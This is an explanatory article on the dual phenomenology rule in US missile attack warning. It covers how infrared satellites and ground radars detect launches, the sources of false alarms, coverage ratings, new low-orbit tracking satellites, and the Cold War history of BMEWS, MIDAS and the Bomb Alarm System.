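# Dual phenomenology: confirming a missile attack with two physically different kinds of sensor

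## Attack warning and the rule of two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two types of sensor, working on different physical principles, must both detect a missile attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Engineers use "phenomenology" to mean the physical trace a sensor responds to, such as heat or a radio echo. The United States applies the rule to warning of nuclear attack, using infrared satellites, which pick up the hot exhaust of a rising rocket, and large ground radars, which bounce radio waves off the missile or its warheads later in the flight.

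Both kinds report into the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), a certified network of sensors, processing centres and communication links that carries warning to national leaders. Some of its working rules are public because a Freedom of Information request produced a redacted copy of SI 534-16 in 2018. This 2011 instruction came from Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) goes through the document point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He says a newer instruction may have replaced it, but considers the basic design no less relevant now.

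Under that instruction, NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, is responsible for assessing an attack against North America. Its commander validates and characterises the sensor reports and warns both governments, but does not decide how to respond. In the United States, only the President has the authority to use nuclear weapons (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025).

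### Half an hour and two ways to be wrong

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes 30 to 35 minutes to fly 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres, according to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026), a study of weapons that fly part of an orbit before dropping on their target. Wright and Fetter estimate that the President could first be alerted as little as 20 minutes before the first explosions.

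In that time, the warning system must first pick out a launch against a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites, which the instruction calls detection. It must then sort missiles that threaten the United States or its allies from rockets that threaten nobody, a step called discrimination. Harmless launches are common. Wright and Fetter count 193 American, 93 Chinese and 17 Russian space launches in 2025, and Hayes puts the number of missiles seen on an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, at between six and 20.

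A warning system can report an attack when there is none, which is a false alarm, or fail to report a real one, which is a missed attack. Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, because a detector that can catch a faint launch also picks up more noise. According to Strategic Command's instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

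The right balance between false reports and missed missiles depends on how much harm each does. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, American commanders have chosen "assured" warning, which means they send reports as fast as possible and accept that more will be false. A soldier who takes cover for nothing loses only a few minutes. In the theatre warning system, as crews call this regional service, a "false report" calls for a cancellation message, whereas a missed missile counts as "mission failure". For strategic warning, the kind that reaches the President, the preference is reversed, and the instruction repeatedly requires information to be "unambiguous". Hayes calls this requirement "misleading if not delusional", since real information usually arrives degraded. He has a point, but the requirement does show that the command fears false reports more than missed missiles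 at this level.

Engineering alone does not determine whether a false alarm is worse than a missed attack, and countries may judge this differently. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an article on China's warning system, cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on artificial intelligence. It found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives, which in missile warning are missed attacks. Technical papers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis.

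### Why a false alarm is dangerous

Launch on warning means launching missiles in retaliation after detecting an attack but before its warheads explode. The argument for having the option is that silos do not move and an adversary knows where they are, so a President who waits may lose the missiles inside them. But nobody can call an ICBM back. A government that always waits for the first explosion will learn within about half an hour that a false alarm was false. Launch on warning gives up that check, so avoiding a mistaken launch depends on the accuracy of the warning.

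Whether the United States has such a policy depends partly on terminology. Many writers use "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" to mean the same thing. A State Department fact sheet denies that the country has a launch-on-warning doctrine, and War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* quotes it against two critics of American posture. Wright and Fetter describe an option that the United States maintains for its silo-based ICBMs. The denial and the description are compatible, since a state can keep an option in its plans without adopting it as doctrine, and the option is enough to make a false alarm dangerous.

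Experts disagree about how dangerous it is to have the option of launching when sensors indicate incoming missiles. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, some believe that this option, combined with the President's sole authority to order a launch, leaves the President only minutes to decide and is the most likely cause of a miscalculation. Defenders of the posture reply that the President doesn't have to launch on such a warning, and that American forces could survive a first strike. The Biden administration took this position in its 2022 policy.

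The defenders seem to be right about the weapons. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroyed a large fraction of a force spread over hundreds of silos, dispersed bombers and hidden submarines. But there are far fewer command centres and leaders, and an attack on them would put pressure on a President to decide early even if the submarines were safe. In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress ordered a study of ways to give the President more time. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues name a launch on false warning as one of the worries behind the request.

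### Different physics, and other things that come in pairs

In the standard definition, from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), dual phenomenology draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites. Being independent and using different physical principles are separate conditions.

Two sensors are independent if a false alarm in one makes a false alarm in the other no more likely. Using sensors that rely on different physics is one way to achieve this. A reflection that an infrared detector registers as a rocket plume returns no echo to a radar thousands of kilometres away, so the radar is unlikely to raise the same false alarm. But if the reports of both sensors pass through one computer, a single fault there can make both of them wrong. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault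 or event makes several supposedly separate channels wrong at once. Different physics at the sensor does not protect against a common cause further along, so checking whether two confirmations are independent means examining the whole route from the sky to the commander.

The rule is an example of diversity, the use of sensors that work differently and so tend to fail differently. Redundancy is the use of more sensors of one kind, such as a second infrared satellite that keeps the system running if the first breaks. Under SI 534-16, the theatre warning system's satellite sensors are rated fully capable over an area only when two of them can see all of it from different angles. This "stereo" view also allows the system to locate a missile in three dimensions. Hayes counts it among the checks against error, which is reasonable because a glint visible from one angle may not be visible from another.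 But both satellites detect heat, so the second may not rule out a hot object that is not an attacking missile.

Sending one sensor's report over two communication lines makes the report more likely to arrive, but no more likely to be true. The ITW/AA system sends the same sensor message over a fast link that would probably not survive an attack and over a slower link that is more likely to survive, so that at least one copy gets through. Software at the receiving end then deletes the second copy, because a duplicate could look like a second detection when only one sensor had detected anything.

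The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before anything irreversible happens with a nuclear weapon, which guards against a rogue or mistaken individual. Hayes warns against confusing it with "two-action release", in which a single operator in the theatre system must press the release button twice to send a missile report. The second press guards against an accidental one, and a site commander may drop it in a crisis. Neither safeguard adds evidence about whether missiles are flying, so two officers reading the same faulty screen can make the same mistake.

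### Three versions of the rule

Writers on the subject mean different things when they state the rule, and the differences matter for what a false alarm can lead to.

Wright and Fetter write that the United States has long required ground radars to confirm a satellite warning before it has high confidence that it is under attack. They add that, under current doctrine, it can launch silo-based ICBMs on warning only if both early-warning satellites and early-warning radars have detected the attack.

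Richter and Tom give only a condition on action, and theirs is broader. They say two different information sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. Taken literally, this would prevent a response even after warheads had landed, if the radars had been destroyed first. They presumably mean a launch before impact. Later in the article, they describe the two confirmations as coming from physically distinct systems with "independent assessment chains", which requires separate people and software to interpret the data as well as different detectors.

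SI 534-16 uses the phrase in defining "warning coverage," a readiness measure that reflects the ITW/AA system's capability to provide dual phenomenology detection of missile launches from land and sea. Strategic Command bases the measure on separate ratings for the infrared and radar systems. Each system is green if it covers at least 75 percent of a defined threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 percent, and red below 25. This version of dual phenomenology concerns what the sensors could detect on a given day and doesn't require anyone to do anything when an alarm comes in. Even if both systems are green, their coverage might overlap on only half of the area, and a launch from the other half could not be confirmed by a second system.

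Suppose satellites report fifty launches and the radars have not yet detected anything. Under the confidence version, NORAD cannot treat the attack as confirmed, though it may well have alerted the President. Under the retaliation version, the silo missiles are not launched. Under the coverage version, nothing has changed, because the ratings are still green.

From here on, dual phenomenology means the confidence version, in which an attack counts as confirmed only when both kinds of sensor have detected it. Doctrine uses that confirmation as a condition for launching, and confirmation requires coverage by both kinds of sensor. However, in the decision timeline that Wright and Fetter reproduce, the warning teams must first report a level of confidence some minutes before any radar could detect the missiles, and they are allowed to report "high". Either "high" means something weaker at that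 stage or practice is less strict than the rule. The retaliation version is also limited because doctrine guides the President, who has sole authority to launch, but is probably not binding.

### What two confirmations establish

When a satellite has detected the plumes and a radar has tracked objects on a path that ends in the defended area, a commander has good grounds to conclude that missiles are flying toward that area. This confirmation is valuable because so much can go wrong with a single sensor, but it does not establish everything the word "attack" implies.

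The launch point may show whose territory the missiles left, but it cannot show who ordered the launch or whether it was authorized. A launch from a submarine in the open ocean reveals even less. Heat and radio echoes carry no information about purpose, so an accident, a renegade crew and a deliberate first strike would look much the same on both sensors.

This limits the false alarms that the rule can catch. The rule works well when one sensor has mistaken a reflection or a fault for a launch. It helps much less when the alarm starts from a real but harmless rocket, because a satellite and a radar can both observe that rocket correctly. Analysts then have to interpret what the sensors detected to tell the rocket from an attack. Wright and Fetter list what American analysts use to recognise a space launch: a known launch centre, a known type of booster, a familiar climb, and the notice to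 pilots that the launching state normally publishes two or more days ahead. These clues can also make an attack look harmless. Wright and Fetter argue that if a state put a nuclear weapon on an ordinary space rocket, launched it from an ordinary space centre and aimed for an ordinary orbit, the weapon would have a good chance of being classed as a satellite and ignored, even though every sensor had worked.

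The sensors also cannot identify a missile's payload in flight. According to Wright and Fetter, no technical means yet exists to tell whether a satellite in orbit carries a nuclear warhead. Similarly, Richter and Tom report a Chinese expert's view that nobody can distinguish a conventional Tomahawk cruise missile from a nuclear one once it is in the air, which might push a state toward using its own weapons first. The ITW/AA system includes one kind of sensor that could establish what a missile was carrying, a set of space-based detectors for nuclear explosions, but these work only after a warhead has exploded, which is too late to launch before impact.

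## Infrared satellites and radars: what each measures and what deceives it

An infrared satellite can detect a missile only while its engine burns. A ground radar can detect it only after it has climbed above the radar's horizon. For an ICBM, this is usually long after the engine has stopped. The two kinds of sensor therefore cover different parts of the flight, and they are also prone to different errors.

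### From exhaust heat to a launch report

Rocket exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate most strongly in a few narrow bands of infrared light. The Defense Support Program (DSP), an American satellite series that began in 1970, uses two of these bands, at wavelengths of 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. But the water vapour and carbon dioxide in air absorb the same wavelengths and hide a rocket during the first part of its climb.

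*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that little reflected sunlight reaches the satellite in these bands, because light that reflects off the sea or a low cloud has to cross the lower atmosphere twice. The Earth therefore looks dark, and a missile's plume stands out against it once it is above the thickest air. But the satellite cannot detect a missile until it reaches a height of 10 to 15 kilometres, which shortens the warning by about a minute.

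A DSP satellite orbits about 22,000 miles up, matching the Earth's rotation, and spins once every ten seconds. According to Air University's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a primer for American officers, its telescope points slightly away from the spin axis, so each turn sweeps a line of more than 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth. A detector passing over a hot source produces a signal proportional to the source's brightness.

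Each reading covers a square of ground about one kilometre across. Digital filters on the satellite remove whatever varies slowly from square to square, such as the glow of a broad cloud bank, and compare the remainder with a fixed threshold. The satellite transmits everything above the threshold, including false detections. According to Forden and colleagues, the transmitted data are only about half of one percent of what the satellite collects.

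Software then compares each bright square with the same square ten seconds before and after. It discards most natural sources because they have hardly moved. A missile has usually moved to a different square by the next scan. If it crosses the satellite's view at one kilometre a second, it covers ten squares between scans. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese proposal from 2021 that combines several scans within a "prediction gate", the area where a real target should appear next.

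A series of positions gives the missile's heading, and tracing the line backwards gives an approximate launch point. A scanning satellite looks at the same area once every ten seconds, so it gets only about twenty sightings of an ICBM whose engines burn for four or five minutes. A staring sensor keeps its detectors pointed at one area and can measure it far more often, but its view is narrower. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which succeeded DSP, uses both methods.

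Soviet designers dealt with sunlight differently. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* contrasts DSP, which looks down on the whole surface, with Soviet satellites that looked towards the edge of the Earth. From that grazing angle, most of a missile's powered flight appears against black space. But the light has to pass through much more air, and at 4.3 micrometres the missile remains hidden until it is 30 to 40 kilometres up. Reflected sunlight still caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983.

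The Soviet satellites also sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, which gave analysts a detailed record of the natural background. DSP's on-board filters discard most data of this kind. Forden and colleagues think such a record could eventually help produce satellites that are more sensitive and raise fewer false alarms.

Once the engines stop, the plume disappears and the satellite can no longer track the missile. Its last measurements of position and speed allow a rough estimate of the target area, but at ICBM range an error of one metre per second in the final speed moves the predicted impact point by several kilometres.

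### From radio pulse to predicted impact

A radar transmits a short pulse of radio energy and measures the echo. The distance to the target is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo that arrives after 37 thousandths of a second comes from about 5,550 kilometres away. If the target is approaching, the echo returns at a slightly higher frequency. Half of that shift, multiplied by the wavelength, gives the target's speed along the line of sight.

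The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance. An object twice as far away returns one-sixteenth as much energy. Air University illustrates the limit with PAVE PAWS, a type of radar built mainly to detect missiles from submarines off the American coasts. At its extreme range of about 3,000 nautical miles (5,550 kilometres), it can detect an object the size of a small car, but it can detect smaller objects only at shorter range.

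The PAVE PAWS radar has two fixed faces, each with about 1,800 small antenna elements. A computer steers the beam by controlling the energy fed to each element. The beam can change direction in milliseconds, whereas a moving dish may need up to a minute, so the radar can keep searching the horizon while returning to objects it has already found. A second computer takes over if the first fails, but it doesn't add a physically different kind of sensor.

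A radar gets an object's position from one echo and its track from repeated echoes. A warhead above the atmosphere is coasting, so its path depends almost entirely on gravity. Software can calculate the rest of the path, including where it meets the ground, from the warhead's position and velocity at one moment. The radar can distinguish a warhead from the thousands of objects in orbit because their paths do not meet the ground. This distinction is least reliable in the first seconds of a track, when the velocity estimate is based on only a few echoes.

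The Earth's curvature limits a radar's range, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes in arguing for more sensors in space. For a radar at sea level, an object at height *h* clears the horizon at a distance of √(2*Rh* + *h*²), where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. A warhead 1,200 kilometres up, near the top of a typical ICBM path, comes into view at about 4,100 kilometres, and an object 80 kilometres up comes into view at about 1,000 kilometres. The real distances are somewhat shorter, because radars do not normally search down to the horizon. For a weapon that spends its flight in low orbit, The Space Review puts the radar warning at as little as five minutes.

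A radar can also track an object without identifying it. In 1995, Russian radars measured the height and speed of a research rocket well enough to raise an alarm, but too coarsely to distinguish it from a missile launched by an American submarine.

### Boost phase and coasting flight

For an ICBM, the satellite covers most of the boost phase, when the engines burn, and the radar covers the later part of the coast. Neither sensor measures anything in between. Forden and colleagues estimate that in 1995 Russian satellites would have reported a launch from the American missile fields within minutes, tens of minutes before the missiles rose above the horizon of Russia's radars.

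The gap delays confirmation but also strengthens it. A brief disturbance that fools the satellite two minutes after a supposed launch will probably be over by the time the missile should reach the radar's field of view. The radar track must also fit the launch point, heading and time that the satellite reported, which a stray echo is unlikely to do.

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may rise above the radar's horizon while its engines are still burning, so that both sensors observe it during the same few minutes. The sensors still rely on different physics, but there is little separation in time between their observations.

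Cueing a radar, or directing it to search a particular area based on another sensor's report, can also weaken independence. It makes the radar more likely to find a real missile. But if the crew expects a missile in that area, or the software accepts weaker echoes there, a false satellite report makes a false radar report more likely too. The two reports are most independent when the radar finds the object during its ordinary search.

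### Causes of false reports

The list of background noise in Strategic Command's instruction, which Hayes reproduces, does not sort the causes by sensor. Physics can be used to sort them roughly and to identify which ones the ordinary checks should remove.

Reflected sunlight causes the most trouble when it comes from high cloud, because less air lies above the cloud to absorb it. Fires are easier to reject because they stay in one place. The warning satellites still detect them, and the Department of the Air Force says civilian agencies use the sensors to study wildfires and geological activity.

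Jet afterburners are harder to rule out than fires because they are both hot and moving. A supersonic bomber travelling at half a kilometre a second crosses five squares between DSP scans, so the test that filters out fires does not exclude it. Hayes notes that the early satellites picked up many such events, and that the United States set up a project called Fast Walker to exploit the data on Soviet Backfire bombers. An aircraft should be distinguishable from a rocket because it does not keep climbing and accelerating.

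Satellites and debris return real radar echoes, but their orbits can be mistaken for attack paths. The moon also returns echoes, from much farther away, as operators of a new American warning radar in Greenland discovered in 1960. Aurora reflects radio waves because it consists partly of electrically charged air. Solar radio noise and other transmitters add energy that the radar did not send. This energy is more likely to hide a missile than to imitate one, although random peaks in the noise can still cross the detection threshold.

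| Cause | Effect on infrared satellite | Effect on ground radar | Could one event affect both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on high cloud | Bright spot that may resemble a plume | None | No |
| Wildfire or volcano | Steady hot spot | None | No |
| Jet afterburner | Moving hot spot | Echo if the aircraft is close enough | Unlikely |
| Detector fault or particle strike | Spurious signal | None | No |
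| Satellite or orbital debris | Possible glint of sunlight | Real echo, open to misreading | Possible |
| Moon | Bright source in a known position | Delayed echo | Unlikely |
| Aurora | Glow in the upper atmosphere | Echo from charged air | Yes |
| Solar radio noise | None directly | Raised noise level | No, but see below |
| Radio interference | Possible corruption of the data link | Noise or false echoes | Only if it reaches both |
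| Meteor or re-entering debris | Brief hot streak | Echo from the object or its trail | Yes |
| Harmless rocket | Real plume | Real echo | Yes |
| Fault in shared software or a shared data link | False or missing report | False or missing report | Yes |

The solar storm that produces radio noise can also strengthen the aurora and send charged particles into an infrared satellite's electronics, although the radio noise itself does not disturb the infrared detector. These effects arrive at different times and would not normally together produce a false missile track. Still, the sun is a possible common cause of disturbances in both kinds of sensor, which a row-by-row list may not show.

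A "yes" in the last column may mean little in practice, and meteors are an example. Space.com's *Planetary defense* describes a fireball over the South Atlantic that American government satellites detected, with its peak brightness at about 90 kilometres up. Over Alaska in April 2025, weather radar detected falling meteorites, but the government sensors did not report the fireball. Either kind of sensor can therefore detect a meteor, though neither case involved both a warning satellite and a warning radar. A fireball also lasts only seconds, so a scanning satellite can observe it once or twice at most, and its trail does not follow an ICBM's path.

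Harmless rockets and shared faults are therefore the more serious causes in the table. The table does not rank the causes by frequency because, according to Hayes, nobody has published current figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

An attacker could also disable the sensors. Postol (2022) describes how X-rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would ionise the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, creating a layer that absorbs radar signals. The defender could then miss an attack, or at least be unable to confirm it. Requiring two kinds of sensor gives an enemy a reason to blind one of them, although such an explosion would itself be a strong sign of hostilities.

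### What a second infrared satellite adds

A single satellite can measure only the direction of a hot spot. The source could be anywhere along the line of sight, on the ground or fifty kilometres above it, so software has to assume a typical climb to place it. With "stereo" coverage, a second satellite supplies another line of sight, and the missile is where the two cross.

The theatre system requires full stereo coverage, a stricter standard than the strategic infrared rating, whose published definition does not mention stereo. Theatre commanders accept more false reports, but they probably need stereo for accuracy. Theatre messages must include an estimated time and place of impact, and a short-range missile burns too briefly to allow many sightings.

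Viewing launches in stereo requires more satellites than basic coverage does. Three DSP satellites were enough to view nearly the whole Earth, and by 2000 the United States had five active. According to Forden and colleagues, the extra two watched areas of special concern and improved the accuracy of trajectory estimates for launches there.

Stereo also removes some false alarms, since two satellites seldom pick up the same glint. Forden and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the Soviet Union added satellites in geostationary orbit to those it already had in long elliptical orbits. Even if both satellites pick up a reflection, stereo gives its height, so operators can rule out a rocket if the bright spot stays at cloud level.

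An afterburner radiates heat in many directions, so it can produce the same false reading in two satellites. The satellites also use the same infrared bands and, in the American system, the same ground processing. Hayes describes a single mission control station that fuses the satellite data and sends event reports to both the theatre and the strategic systems.

### Low-orbit tracking satellites

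The United States is building another layer of infrared sensors, much closer to the Earth. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the programme in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body, buys the satellites in batches called tranches. It plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years and to replace each tranche about five years after launch.

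The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* summarises GAO's findings on the network, which would have at least 300 to 500 satellites when complete, some for tracking missiles and others for passing data. It needs that many because a satellite in low orbit moves quickly over the ground and can observe any one place for only about ten minutes. A demonstration tranche, which began launching in 2023, included eight missile-warning satellites. An agency official told GAO that the tranche had tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight.

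Operational use has not begun. In October 2025 the agency said Tranche 1 would provide its first capability from 2027, and by January 2026 its next launches had slipped into this year. GAO also found that the agency had not assessed how mature its critical technologies were. Combatant commands told GAO that nobody had asked for their views on the missile-tracking demonstrations.

Infrared satellites in higher orbits are to work alongside this layer. SIGNAL Media's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial* describes plans for a network of smaller satellites in medium orbit. SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor* reports that both next-generation sensors for geosynchronous orbit are ready and the first satellite is complete. The polar part of the programme is less secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Push for More New Sensors to Track Hypersonic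 and Ballistic Missiles* says the Space Force wanted to cancel it, but three of the four defence committees in Congress objected.

During the boost phase, the low-orbit satellites do not add a second phenomenon, because they detect the same hot exhaust as DSP and SBIRS. After burnout, they must detect the much weaker warmth of the missile or warhead itself against cold space. This is a different source, observed later, and a cloud reflection or a forest fire would not produce a matching track. Such a track would provide much of the same information as a radar, including a predicted impact point, and could do so before the missile crosses a radar's horizon.

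Tracking a cool warhead by satellite would still be an infrared measurement. The sensor measures direction and needs a second viewpoint to determine distance, whereas a radar measures distance directly from its own pulse. Satellites of one design may also share a detector flaw or a software error, and a solar storm could disturb many of them at once. These satellites therefore do not provide a second phenomenon under the standard definition of dual phenomenology, even if tracking a cool warhead is a better check than observing the plume again.

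The strongest arguments for relying more on space are about coverage and survival. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a think tank, argues that ground radars cannot track low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough, and that SBIRS alone will not give adequate warning against China or Russia. Fixed radars are also easy to find. Millennium Post's *Eyes in the sky, radars on the ground* reports that Iran has destroyed American radars in the Middle East, though these were not the northern radars that face the ICBM routes. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit have a similar weakness because they are few and their positions are predictable, but a large low-orbit network would lose less capability with each satellite destroyed.

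There seems to be no published official proposal to rely on space-based sensing alone for strategic confirmation. GAO describes the low-orbit network as a complement to existing systems. The Department of the Air Force states that DSP and SBIRS reports or radar data "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning", and calls the satellites and the ground radars separate and distinct systems. The United States is also still investing in radar. The Space Force accepted the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska for operations in December 2025, according to SatNews' *US Space Force Combat Forces Command Declares Operational Acceptance* (2025).

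## How the requirement arose

The dates fit badly with the common account that the rule grew out of the false alarms of the 1960s. American radars did mistake the moon and other harmless things for missiles in that decade, and a working infrared satellite would have helped officers dismiss the alarms. But the Pentagon declined to deploy infrared satellites two months after one group of radar alarms, and it had already decided to build them before another group occurred.

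### The moon over Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of three radar stations facing the Arctic routes from the Soviet Union. The first, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. On 5 October the moon rose into its beams, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history.

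Officers had almost nothing to check the alarm against. The station at Clear, Alaska, did not begin operating until June 1961, and the one at Fylingdales, England, not until September 1963. No warning satellite was in service. Thule had four search radars, each sweeping two flat beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. The designers had planned to add tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit delayed them, and the first was not ready until July 1961.

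That left the radar's own data. If the echoes had come from missiles, the computer should have predicted where they would land, but it made no predictions. According to Ray, this is why NORAD treated the alarm as false. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, also treated the alarm as false, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. The moon's slow climb was another clue. It took 20 minutes to rise from the lower beam to the upper one, whereas a missile would take only a minute or two, by a rough calculation.

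Popular versions of the story add a more dramatic check. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD officer named Slemon calls off the alert because the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their leader, Khrushchev, who was visiting New York. Neither Ray's account of the alarm nor that of Wainstein and colleagues includes this.

### Repairing the radars

The Air Force responded to the moon alarm by changing the radar to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. False reports then came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment, so the Air Force fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the equipment into screened rooms. These reports had appeared in only one of the two beams, which helped NORAD's staff discount them. But satellites and their debris crossed both beams, at Thule and at Clear, and looked more like missiles. A modification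 in July 1961 stopped them from setting off alarms.

Ray considered the false alarm problem solved by early 1962. His official history may well be too optimistic, but it shows that the Air Force thought the solution was a better radar. Where it wanted a check on that radar, it usually wanted another radar. Five years later, when Clear received a tracking radar, one of the stated purposes was to "provide credibility" to the search radars there, according to NORAD's history of 1966 (NORAD, 1967). The tracking radar mainly added redundancy, since both types of radar depend on echoes.

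The Air Force was also concerned about false alarms before anyone had built a BMEWS station. In its requirement of November 1957, it asked for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects.

Several more false warnings, some involving NORAD, occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and remained almost unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). In one, a satellite came into view of a New Jersey radar while operators were running a test tape of a simulated attack. The radar reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, but there was no explosion at the predicted time of impact.

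In May 1967, radio noise from a solar flare swamped the BMEWS radars, and the Air Force at first suspected Soviet jamming. Forecasters who had been observing the sun identified the real cause.

The 1967 incident counts as a false alarm of attack, even though a swamped radar does not report missiles, because NORAD regarded jamming as a warning in itself. In 1965 it advised against buying a device that would have helped the radars detect a raid through noise jamming, partly because hostile jamming of BMEWS already gave "definite warning". Wainstein and colleagues similarly note that an enemy who blacked out or attacked the radars would give up some of the surprise. This reasoning holds when an enemy causes the interference, but it also means that a natural disturbance can look like the start of an attack. Infrared satellites would have helped in 1967 by showing that nobody had launched anything.

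### Waiting for the flash

The Air Force acquired one check in this period that used different physics from radar. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a very short burst of light, a dip while the shock wave hides the fireball, and then a longer burst. Few other events produce this double flash. The optical instrument that detects it dates from 1948, according to computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022). The telegraph company Western Union built a network of these sensors around likely targets and connected them to the military command centres.

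The Bomb Alarm System became operational on 1 September 1962, after the moon alarm but before the Cuban crisis. NORAD's history for the second half of that year lists sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States, as well as at Thule and Clear. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* dates the system from 1961 to 1967, but NORAD's start date is more precise and comes from a record made at the time.

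The museum says the Bomb Alarm System was meant to confirm whether an attack had really happened, which would help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake. That would make it the first independent check on the radars. The older documents emphasize confirmation less. NORAD described a system for reporting the time and place of explosions, and Wainstein and colleagues added that it was meant to show the intensity and pattern of an attack. A network that reports explosions can serve all these purposes, regardless of which one persuaded the Air Force to fund it.

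BMEWS predicted roughly when and where warheads would land. If that time passed and no sensor in the area reported a flash, the warning was probably false. The sensors covered only about a hundred places, however, so the lack of a report was weaker evidence if the predicted impact was somewhere else.

NORAD's history also describes a more ambitious project, 477L, to detect explosions around Washington. Its prototype was to combine sensors for ground shaking, light and radio energy. So by 1962 the Air Force was already planning to use several physical effects to confirm a single event, though only for explosions and not for missiles in flight.

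Both systems work only after a warhead has gone off. This limitation mattered less in the early 1960s than it did later, because the main military use of a radar warning was to get bombers into the air before missiles hit their bases. Wainstein and colleagues point out that bombers could take off on an ambiguous warning and return if it proved false. Confirmation before impact becomes essential only when a government is considering launching missiles, because it cannot call them back.

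Detonation sensors still have a role in confirming an attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives infrared and nuclear detonation sensors, not infrared and radar, as its example of two independent sources.

### MIDAS, the satellite that stayed experimental

Work on detecting missiles by their heat began well before the moon alarm. Richelson (2013), in *Space-Based Early Warning*, traces it to American research on rocket flames in 1948 and to a 1955 RAND study by William Kellogg and Sidney Passman, which suggested that satellites might be able to detect this heat. By November 1958 the Air Force had a programme called the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS). Plans from 1959 proposed 20 satellites about 1,000 miles up, and then 12 at 2,000 miles.

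In March 1959, President Eisenhower's science advisers compared BMEWS with MIDAS and with a fleet of U-2 aircraft carrying infrared detectors. They concluded that building MIDAS was not yet justified. Richelson's summary presents the three systems as alternative ways to detect a launch, with no suggestion that one should confirm another.

The first MIDAS satellite fell into the Atlantic in February 1960. The second reached orbit in May, but its communication link soon failed, so NORAD could not use it that October. Critics also doubted the idea itself, because sunlit clouds and the Earth's glow might hide a missile or look like one. In November 1961 a Defense Department review group wrote in a draft report that nobody could predict whether a useful version would be possible within ten years.

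In August 1962, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered the Air Force to drop its plans to deploy MIDAS. General Bernard Schriever, who ran Air Force weapons development, objected that McNamara was wrong to expect early warning to become less important. On 28 December, two months after the false radar alarms of the Cuban crisis, McNamara's deputy told the Air Force that it was still unwise to make MIDAS operational. He thought several less risky systems might together do the same job. His decision suggests that the false alarms had not created a strong demand for a second kind of sensor.

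In May 1963, MIDAS 7 observed American Minuteman and Polaris tests, finally demonstrating that a satellite could detect missile launches. The Pentagon still did not deploy a working system, because of the cost and because officials had not settled what else a warning satellite should do. After two successful tests in 1966 showed that the sensor could pick up even a dim Soviet submarine missile, the Pentagon decided to go ahead. The programme that became DSP was under way by March 1967, two months before the solar flare.

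### Why the Pentagon bought warning satellites

The main arguments for DSP were that it could give earlier warning and detect weapons that BMEWS might miss. Wainstein and colleagues report that satellites were expected to extend the warning of an ICBM attack over the pole from BMEWS's 15 minutes to perhaps 27. The Soviet Union was also testing a part-orbital weapon that could approach from the south, behind the northern radars. A satellite could detect the launch whichever direction the weapon then took.

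Another reason was to confirm radar reports. One benefit the study lists is making other sensors more credible by adding evidence from an alternative system, "confirmatory or not". The words "or not" matter because a second sensor is a useful check only if it can also contradict the first. The early case for MIDAS seems to have included the same benefit, since a working satellite could have shown whether a BMEWS alarm followed a real launch.

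According to Wainstein and colleagues, the "chief attraction" of the DSP satellites was the chance to assess an attack and so choose a response, rather than to confirm that an attack was under way. The nuclear war plan allowed a President to strike some countries and spare others, or to withhold attacks on Moscow and Peking. Exercises showed that with the existing sensors he would have to choose while knowing little more than the rough number of warheads, their approximate times and areas of impact, and perhaps the country they came from. The satellites were expected to show whether an attack was large or small and whether it was aimed at cities or military bases.

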